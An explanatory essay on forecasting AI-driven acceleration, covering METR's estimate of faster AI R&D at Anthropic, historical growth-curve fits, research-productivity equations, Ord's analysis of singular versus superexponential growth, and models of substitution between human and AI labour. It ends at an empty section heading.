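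Similar problems arise when forecasters ask whether a trend has recently become steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons.

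Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also tried other ways of analysing the benchmarks, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The interval excludes 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, because a confidence interval takes the method of analysis as given. METR's overall judgement allowed for a wider range, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

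One assumption METR changed was whose models to count. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The date of the bend matters too. In spring 2026, Anthropic drew two-part trends through its scores up to Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the second part was 1.9 times as steep as the first. With the bend at Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, the second part was 4.3 times as steep but covered only two months.

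A forecaster must also decide whether the trend changed slope or jumped, because a jump adds the same amount to every later score, while a steeper slope adds more each year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) suspected that the larger Mythos models had caused a one-time jump in scores, on top of any change in slope. Allowing for both reduced the increase in slope to 1.63 times, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos.

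Even if forecasters agree that a trend has bent upward, it could continue in more than one way. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's scores had also begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's acceleration came about a year later, so each company had sped up once, and Anthropic's might be the same one-off gain from training models to reason.

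If nostalgebraist is right, the new line should stay straight, but if AI assistance is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. The scores so far are too few and too noisy to settle this. Epoch AI found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. For the fourth, a single straight line fit best, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have been missed.

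Outsiders have less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. More disclosure might not settle the question, because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### A population forecast that expired in 2026

AI time horizons go back only to 2019, but forecasters have fitted similar curves to much longer series. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They took about two dozen estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years and fitted a hyperbola:

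N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Since the exponent is almost 1, doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. They explained this by suggesting that people cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming the natural limits on its size. They gave a margin of about five and a half years for the date when the curve reaches infinity, which covered uncertainty about the parameters but not about whether the curve was a hyperbola.

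On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. The curve had gone wrong long before, but the totals were slow to show it:

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

The curve's growth rate is 0.99 / (2026.87 − t), which gives 1.5% in 1960 and 1.9% in 1975. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, above the curve's rate, then fell below it in the mid-1970s. By then the population was so far above the curve that the curve didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. For about thirty years after growth peaked, anyone who checked only the population totals would have thought the forecast was slightly too low.

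Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Child mortality fell, schooling and incomes rose, and contraception spread, so better technology no longer led to proportionally more people. Family size had already fallen in much of Europe and North America before 1960. A forecaster could have known this, but not from world population totals alone.

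### Two histories of the world economy

A similar dispute about world output remains open. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described the history of output as a few exponentials, each much faster than the last. Output doubled roughly every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under modern industry. The growth rate is steady within each mode and rises when one mode replaces another. Hanson took this as weak evidence that another mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days.

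David Roodman used a single equation for the whole period since 10,000 BCE in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without its random shocks, it is

dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B),

where *Y* is world output and *s* sets the overall pace. If *B* were 0, growth would be exponential. Roodman's estimate was about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 46%. Any *B* above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date, and in Roodman's central estimate half of the simulated futures got there by 2047.

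Both forms reproduce the long acceleration, but they differ over the past half-century. World output has grown roughly fivefold since 1970, so under Roodman's equation the growth rate should have more than doubled, but it has fallen. Roodman's model includes random shocks that can account for this, whereas Hanson's form predicts steady growth within a mode. That favours Hanson, but his form is also more flexible. A sum of four exponentials, one of the versions he fitted, has eight parameters, and one can always add another exponential after growth has changed pace. The forecast of a next mode also rests on only two or three earlier switches.

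More data from the distant past would not help much, because for most of the period the output figures are population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person, usually close to subsistence. The early part of the series therefore largely repeats the population curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted.

Economists often explain that curve by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better technology raises output, and higher output supports more people. The loop ended when families became smaller, because higher output no longer led to more people. If AI systems can do research, higher output could pay for more of them, and the loop might resume. Past totals can't show how strong it would be, because that depends on how much progress each additional researcher brings.

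## What do equations for research progress assume?

How much progress another researcher brings depends on how many others are already at work and on how much they have already discovered. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, put both effects into an equation that many models of AI research now use. In their notation it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

*A* is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, *L* is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall pace. In AI forecasts, *A* usually stands for software efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, so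 *A* rose 700-fold on that measure.

The exponent λ sets how much extra parallel effort speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of advances if λ = 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ = 0.75 (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68), because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The other exponent, β, sets how quickly advances get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". With the same number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so at β = 1 the growth rate halves.

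### When humans do the research

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, which reduces the equation to dA/dt = δLA, so technology grows at the rate δL. A research force of constant size can then sustain exponential growth forever, and doubling its size doubles the growth rate. Jones argued that this link between the number of researchers and the growth rate conflicts with the record of industrialised economies, which had employed ever more researchers without growing faster.

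If β is above 0, a fixed research force cannot sustain exponential growth. Solving the equation for constant *L* gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδL^λ × t,

so A^β rises by the same amount every month. At β = 1 that is the linear curve, whose first ten doublings took 341 years in the earlier example. At β = 0.5, *A* grows with the square of time. Even a tiny β has this effect eventually. At β = 0.05 each doubling takes only 3.5% longer than the last, but the growth rate still sinks towards zero.

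Technology keeps growing exponentially only if the research force does too. Its growth rate then settles at λ/β times that of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of the world's total research effort at less than 5% a year. With effort growing at 5%, λ = 0.75 and β = 1, technology grows by 3.75% a year. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because the growth in researchers, which sets this rate, comes from outside the model. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, wrote that population size in models of this kind generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. It affects the growth rate if β is 0 and the level if β is positive.

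### When AI does the research

Suppose AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = kA for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), with c = δk^λ.

The percentage growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β). It rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1. Forecasters call this ratio the returns to research effort. If it is above 1, the model produces a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no additional hardware or human researchers. If it is below 1, progress slows even though AI does everything.

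Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ at 0.75 and a first doubling of 4 months, two values of β give very different futures:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling, with a fixed human workforce | 41% longer than the last | twice as long as the last |
| Each doubling, with AI doing all the research | 16% shorter than the last | 19% longer than the last |
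| Ten doublings with AI doing all the research | 21 months | 98 months |
| Infinite | after 25 months | never |

Automation helps in both columns, but it reverses the slowdown in only one.

The *AI 2027* forecasters' rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last is a special case of this equation. It requires 2^(β−λ) = 0.9, so λ − β ≈ 0.15 and the exponent on *A* is about 1.15. They applied the rule to time horizons rather than software efficiency, so only the mathematical form matches. Still, someone who derived the 10% from this equation would have to defend assumptions that a curve drawn against time leaves unstated, namely full automation, a value for each exponent and AI labour that grows in proportion to *A*.

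That last claim is easiest to defend when *A* measures how efficiently AI systems run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that if *A* measures training efficiency, progress gives a company better researchers rather than more of them. They call it potentially questionable to assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding up researchers in this way at all, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If talent matters more than this method assumes, better AI systems could speed up research by more than the equation predicts.

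### Estimates of the returns to research effort

Forecasters can estimate the returns to research effort, λ/β, without knowing either exponent. While technology grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio λ/β is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort.

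Returns can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find, as happened with computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over that period density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives returns of roughly 5. The comparison with AI is loose because their measure of effort was spending, which includes equipment, and Chan and colleagues note that the returns to labour alone are lower.

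For software, the estimates are much closer to 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns for computer chess. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared doubling times in several areas with the growth of research inputs, and concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision, as did Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also studied language models. Tadepalli collected these results and added an estimate based mainly on the cost of running AI.

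| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought (2025) | Several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
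| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Training efficiency | 1 | none |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most central values are at or above 1, but most ranges include values above and below 1. Cunningham and colleagues reached exactly 1 because they took both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, and they did not know how companies divide their research spending. In Tadepalli's Monte Carlo simulation, the returns exceeded 1 in 56% of draws.

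Much of the disagreement concerns what counts as progress. Tadepalli assumed that research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year and pooled four estimates of efficiency growth. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, comes from the falling price of running AI at a fixed score on science questions and would on its own imply returns of about 1.4. The lowest, 9% a year, counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of training and would imply returns of about 0.1. It comes from work by Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that these scale-independent improvements contributed a factor of only about 2.6. The other improvements contributed a factor of about 2,700, but their full benefit comes only when companies train larger models. It is hard to say whether they belong in *A* when the model holds computing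 hardware fixed, and the equation has no term to separate the two kinds of improvement.

Chan and colleagues list other possible errors. Computing power and the research workforce grew together, so estimates may credit software research with gains that depended on more compute, which would make the returns look too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, which would make the returns look too low. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the number of authors on published papers, and their result depends on which neighbouring fields they included.

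The speed of an explosion depends on the difference λ − β, so even an exact value for λ/β would not determine it. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and started from software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly today's pace. With these values, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months, and the curve reaches infinity less than two months later.

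Their λ is odd because it is above 1, which means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed of progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. If λ were instead 1 and β were 0.72, the returns would be almost unchanged at 1.39, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast. Steady historical growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so it cannot show which pair is right.

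### Superexponential growth without infinity

All of these calculations give technology a fixed exponent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asked how much depends on that choice. In the power-law form dA/dt = kA^p, which Roodman used for world output, growth is exponential if *p* = 1 and singular (reaching infinity in finite time) if *p* > 1. All superexponential growth in this form is therefore singular.

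Ord replaced the power with a general function, dA/dt = f(A). Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, eventually exceeds every fixed level. To find out whether it is also singular, consider how long *A* takes to climb. A small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time, so the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite, *A* reaches infinity at time t*. If it grows without limit, *A* stays finite at every date. (Ord also requires f(A) to stay positive, so that growth never stalls on the way.)

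For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A₀, which is finite, so growth is singular. For f(A) = A, the integral up to any level is the logarithm of that level, which has no limit, and growth is exponential. For f(A) = A × log(A), the percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises forever, so growth is superexponential. But the integral is the logarithm of a logarithm, which also has no limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. It grows as a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power e^t. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, as in the earlier example of a superexponential curve that stays finite.

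Measurements at one moment can't separate this curve from a singular one. Near any given level, A × log(A) behaves like a power law with exponent 1 + 1/ln(A). If *A* counts AI researchers and there are 720 of them, that exponent is 1.15, the same as in the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time. Starting both curves there, with a first doubling of 4 months, gives these dates:

| Doublings completed | Exponent fixed at 1.15 | A × log(A) |
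|---|---|---|
| 5 | month 16 | month 17 |
| 10 | month 26 | month 29 |
| 20 | month 35 | month 45 |
| 100 | month 40 | month 98 |
| Infinitely many | month 40 | never |

After five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, the curves are about two weeks apart. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the functional form, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out singular growth. Returns above 1 are weak evidence for singular growth.

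Economists often argue that steady exponential growth is a "knife-edge" case because *p* would have to be exactly 1. If *p* could be any number in a range, the probability that it is exactly 1 is zero, so steady exponential growth seems vanishingly unlikely, and so does anything between exponential and singular growth. Ord replies that this conclusion depends mostly on the assumed form. The calculation spreads probability over the values of *p* and gives none to functions that are not powers of *A*. Someone who gives A × log(A) even a 5% chance must give at least a 5% chance to superexponential growth without a singularity.

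Such a function could arise if each AI researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learn a little from each other's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the same form for a similar reason. But A × log(A) is also sensitive to small changes. Multiplying it by A^0.01 makes growth singular, while dividing it by A^0.01 eventually makes growth slower than exponential. Ord accepts that slight duplication of effort or slightly harder ideas could move growth out of this narrow range, and would have treated the result as a footnote if it were the only one.

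The form also affects which definitions of an explosion a model meets. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with *A*, and an intelligence explosion as growth that reaches infinity in finite time. If *A* increases at a rate of A × log(A), it meets the first definition but not the second. It also fails Tadepalli's definition, which requires the growth rate to keep rising by at least some fixed percentage for each 1% increase in *A*. In Tadepalli's own model, this definition is equivalent to reaching infinity in finite time, because the model follows a power law in the long run.

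### How long one round of improvement takes

Ord's more important objection is that the continuous equation assumes every improvement contributes to research the instant someone finds it. In practice, an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before that successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

With a fixed generation time, no gain per round is large enough to produce a singularity. If each round adds A² to *A*, starting from 1, the successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 10 trillion. If a round takes three months, *A* reaches about 10 trillion after a year and a half, but it remains finite after any number of rounds. *A* also remains finite if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, because only finitely many of them fit before any date. The continuous version, with dA/dt equal to A²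 per round, becomes infinite after three months.

Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and *A* grows without bound over the rounds. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then half a year, and infinitely many fit into four years. The size of the gain in each round hardly matters. If the *n*th round takes 1/n years, *A* stays finite at every date even if each round multiplies it by 2^A. If the *n*th round takes 1/n^1.01 years, adding just 1/n to *A* in each round is enough for it to reach infinity in finite time.

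A shrinking doubling time is only weak evidence of a singularity. Doubling times can fall towards zero because each round brings larger gains, even if the rounds don't get any shorter. Growth is then superexponential but doesn't reach a singularity. Ord considers this the default under the more realistic description.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving a training process takes months. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes the model a good researcher. Ord therefore sketches progress that starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as generations get shorter, settles into a much faster exponential once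 they can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

### What defenders of the continuous equation can say

Forecasters who use singular curves can reply that they never expected infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. A singular curve can still be useful, just as an exponential curve is useful for the early growth of a population that later levels off. It may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability. For example, Chan and colleagues need their equation to hold for about 8.5 doublings, a 360-fold improvement in software, before progress becomes ten times as fast.

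Over that range, generation time changes the date more than the outcome. If the AI researchers in their calculation improve only once every three months, when a new model comes into use, and everything else stays the same, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 27 months instead of 17. A forecaster could treat the ten-month delay as one more uncertain parameter. Ord's result is much more damaging to claims about what happens afterwards. Once progress is ten times as fast, the continuous curve is less than two months from infinity, while the version with three-month rounds is not approaching infinity. Slower growth need not be safe, as Ord stresses, because AI that made research ten times as fast would still bring a decade of progress each year even if it never accelerated research further.

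Defenders still have to explain why the exponents should stay constant over a 360-fold improvement. Chan and colleagues accept that λ/β must eventually fall below 1 as software nears physical and computational limits, and that nobody knows how far away those limits are. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary "growth spurts" because some kinds of improvement run out early. For instance, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

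The term L^λ also requires extrapolation, because it puts no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Even at λ = 0.75, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 30,000 times as fast. Economists tested the equation on economies and industries whose technology grew by a few per cent a year, where nothing so extreme happened. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes an alternative in which some research has to happen in sequence, however many researchers are available. Whether an explosion occurs then depends on another parameter too, and the historical growth rates behind the usual estimates of λ/β are no longer enough to predict it.

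## How does the ease of replacing human labour with AI decide growth forecasts?

The calculations of an intelligence explosion started from the point where AI does all the research. Before that point people and AI work side by side, and in much of the economy they may do so for a long time. A forecast of economic growth therefore needs an equation for what the two produce together. Economists often use the CES function, in which the elasticity of substitution σ is the same at every mix of inputs. With equal weights it is

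Y = (½H^r + ½M^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

*Y* is output, *H* is human labour and *M* is AI labour. If AI labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to human labour, firms use about σ% more AI labour per hour of human labour.

At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, and output equals the smaller of the two. At σ = 1 the function becomes √(H × M), a Cobb-Douglas form. Robert Solow's 1956 growth model used that form for capital and labour (*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, 2025). As σ grows without limit, output approaches the plain average of *H* and *M*, which makes the inputs perfect substitutes.

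Suppose human labour stays at 1 and AI labour rises from 1. Output starts at 1 in every case and then rises to:

| σ | 10 times the AI labour | 1 million times | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | about 250,000 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | about 500,000 | no ceiling |

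The ceiling is easiest to see at σ = 0.5, where the function simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/H + 1/M). This is the speed of a job with two stages, one done by people and one by AI, which at first take equally long. Even if the AI stage took no time, the human stage would take as long as before, so the job would get done at most twice as fast. For any σ below 1, *r* is negative and M^r shrinks towards zero as *M* grows, so Y approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)) × H, a limit that only more human labour can raise.

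σ also determines which input sets the long-run growth rate. If human labour grows by 1% a year and AI labour doubles every year, long-run output growth is 1% when σ is below 1, 42% when it is exactly 1, and 100% when it is above 1. However, moving σ from just below 1 to just above it changes output little at first. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling on output is so high that even a million-fold increase in AI labour brings output to less than a fifth of it.

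### An economy made of tasks

The worked example keeps AI in one input, but automation means that machines take over work people used to do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models the economy as a chain of tasks, such as tilling, planting and harvesting, and lets the share done by machines rise over time. Within an automated task, a machine can replace a person completely. In this model, the elasticity σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. It is usually set below 1 because, for example, extra harvesting can't make up for a failure to plant.

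*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls the scarce tasks "weak links" and uses 0.3 as its central value for σ. The table below uses that value to show how far output could rise if machines became infinitely productive at a given share of tasks, starting from an economy in which people do everything.

| Share of tasks done by machines | Ceiling if displaced workers stop working | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
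|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |
| 100% | none | none |

The last two columns differ because of another structural choice. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's growth model, the user picks one of these two extremes, and by default every displaced worker moves. At 99% automation, that default alone raises the ceiling a hundredfold.

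Only the last row of the table has a value that approaches infinity. The σ = 0.5 case shows what happens there if the two inputs are treated as two tasks. If AI can do only the second task, a million units of AI labour double output. If it can do both as well as a person, the economy splits its labour evenly and output is about 500,000, the same as if people and AI were perfect substitutes. The value of σ between the tasks no longer matters, because neither task is short of labour.

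Growth can take off without the automated share reaching 100%. With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move between tasks, each halving of the human share raises the ceiling on output 2.7-fold, so the ceiling can keep rising indefinitely if that share keeps shrinking. Whether output accelerates depends on how fast the human share shrinks, a condition Tadepalli derives for AI research.

All this assumes a fixed list of tasks. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, the human share of a fixed list falls towards zero. If new tasks equal to 0.5% of the list also appear each year, and people do them at first, the human share settles at 20%, where automation and new work balance, and there is always a ceiling. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo included both automation and new tasks in a 2018 model. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing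 old tasks, so that a satellite-guided tractor is a new procedure for tilling. One of their technical reasons is that when tasks are weak links, lengthening the list can lower output, because each added task is another possible point of failure.

Assuming a fixed list of tasks makes full automation easier to reach in a model, but adding new tasks would preserve human work only if AI could not do them as soon as they appeared. Most past machines could not take on new tasks because engineers built each one for a particular purpose. A system that learns new work as fast as people do could take them on, but there is no historical example of one.

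### Where the headline results come from

The lowest of the well-known forecasts doesn't depend on a particular σ. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first circulated in 2024) estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. The estimate multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI affects 5% of the work and makes it 15% cheaper, for instance, productivity rises by 0.75%. This rule, a version of Hulten's theorem, is accurate for small changes at any σ. In the worked example, 1% more AI labour raises output by about 0.5% whether σ is 0.5 or 2.

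The rule produces a large number only if its inputs are large, and it leaves out any feedback from higher output to better technology. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, this omits the most important channels, since even a moderate shift towards computer-intensive research could double productivity growth. Leaving out feedback was a reasonable simplification for a ten-year forecast based on AI as it was in 2024, but it makes the forecast uninformative about AI that can do most work. The result also depends on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and used the same kind of calculation to arrive at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

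Jones and Tonetti do include feedback. Automation produces more ideas, and ideas improve the machines, which leads to more automation. Yet if machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Weak links account for much of this. By their formula, infinitely productive software, a sector that makes up about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.75 instead of 0.3, the same change would more than triple output. (These figures leave displaced workers where they are.)

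Jones and Tonetti condense the strength of the feedback into one number, which is roughly

(yearly improvement in human work + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth.

If the result is above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. For American business, inputs of 0.5%, 1.7% and 3% give 0.98 when σ is 0.3. The result would pass 1 at a σ of 0.32 and reach 1.3 at 0.5. It is equally sensitive to the automation rate, which comes from asking ChatGPT to list each sector's tasks and judge how far machines had taken them over in each decade. If the true rate were half as high, the result would be about 0.6.

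Whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1 makes little difference to the medium-term forecast, because growth accelerates very slowly in either case. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version the elasticity was above 1, and output in 2060 was 19% higher than on the old trend. In the March version it was below 1, and output was 13% higher. The assumption about full automation makes even less difference at first. Jones and Tonetti ran the model with a few per cent of tasks reserved for people forever, with a human share that shrinks without vanishing, and with complete automation at a finite date. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year in the first case and becomes infinite in the last, but the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so data from the coming decades could not show which one the economy was on.

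If all machines improve as fast as computers have, with σ still at 0.3, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks stay human. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, May 2026) presents newer simulations in which growth reaches 13%. The same equations can therefore produce almost no acceleration or an explosion within 35 years, depending on the parameter for how fast machines improve.

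In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% growth by 2040. He or she attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model almost entirely to the low σ, which was 0.2 in the version under discussion. That seems overstated, since faster machines change the model's results substantially even with σ held low. But Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the gap between the two forecasts to a disagreement about when robots will do general work as well as a typical person, because σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti extend a century-long pattern in which machines take over a small, steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If general-purpose robots match a typical worker around 2030, as Bayesian Investor predicts, machines will take over the remaining tasks almost all at once, ending the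 pattern.

### Models that assume AI can do everything

GATE restricts σ to values below 1, so unautomated tasks hold back output. This bottleneck is temporary because the model is built so that the share of tasks AI can do rises with the logarithm of computing power until it reaches 100%. An optional setting makes the model's investors unsure whether automation will stall, but it never stalls in the simulated future. The setting therefore represents the investors' doubt about full automation rather than the modellers'.

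After full automation, the economy can add labour by building machines. Output becomes roughly proportional to the stock of machines, so reinvesting part of that output produces more machines, which produce more output. Economists call this "AK" growth, and it is typically much faster than growth that depends on the number of people. GATE has no single headline figure because users choose the settings. It also leaves out any effect of AI on technology outside AI, which lowers its growth forecasts.

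Whether full automation is possible can depend on an assumption few readers would notice, which is whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) presents a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If complexity has no upper limit and automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task. In their baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, output grows by about 18% a year while wages collapse. The difference depends on what the model assumes about the most complex human tasks, and today's automation provides no evidence about those.

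Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, takes this furthest by assuming that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including therapy and physical labour, and that computing power grows without limit. Long-run output is then proportional to computing power plus the computing equivalent of human skills. This holds whatever production function the economy started with, so a σ of 0.3 and a σ of 3 lead to the same kind of growth. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in the arts or hospitality. Total wages would be no lower than before if computing power and skills are the only scarce inputs, but labour's share of income would go to zero.

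Output then grows as fast as computing power. When AI also does the science, the growth rate is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With computing power growing 20% a year and β = 1, output grows 40% a year. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, but this depends on computing power growing at a fixed rate regardless of output. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on computers at a constant price, growth in computing power would speed up along with output, and output in Restrepo's equations would reach infinity at a finite date for any β.

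*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It doesn't use a production function, but it adds AI and human cognitive labour into one total, which amounts to assuming they are perfect substitutes. AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour, so soon after the two are equal, the total grows almost as fast as AI labour. If they were combined with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, growth in AI labour after they became equal could at most double the effective total. The paper does expect slower progress where research needs expensive or lengthy experiments, but it doesn't include this bottleneck in the sum.

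| Forecast | Growth | Assumptions that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | less than 0.1 points a year extra | a small share of work, no feedback |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as before | 2.5% a year by 2075 | low σ, gradual automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve like computers | infinite around 2060 | faster machines, no permanently human tasks |
| GATE | depends on the user's settings | full automation, no effect on other technology |
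| Korinek and Suh, baseline AGI scenario | about 18% a year | limited complexity of human tasks |
| Restrepo | as fast as computing power, or faster with AI science | all work feasible for AI, computing power independent of output |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | a century of technology in under ten years | AI and human effort add up |

### What is known about σ

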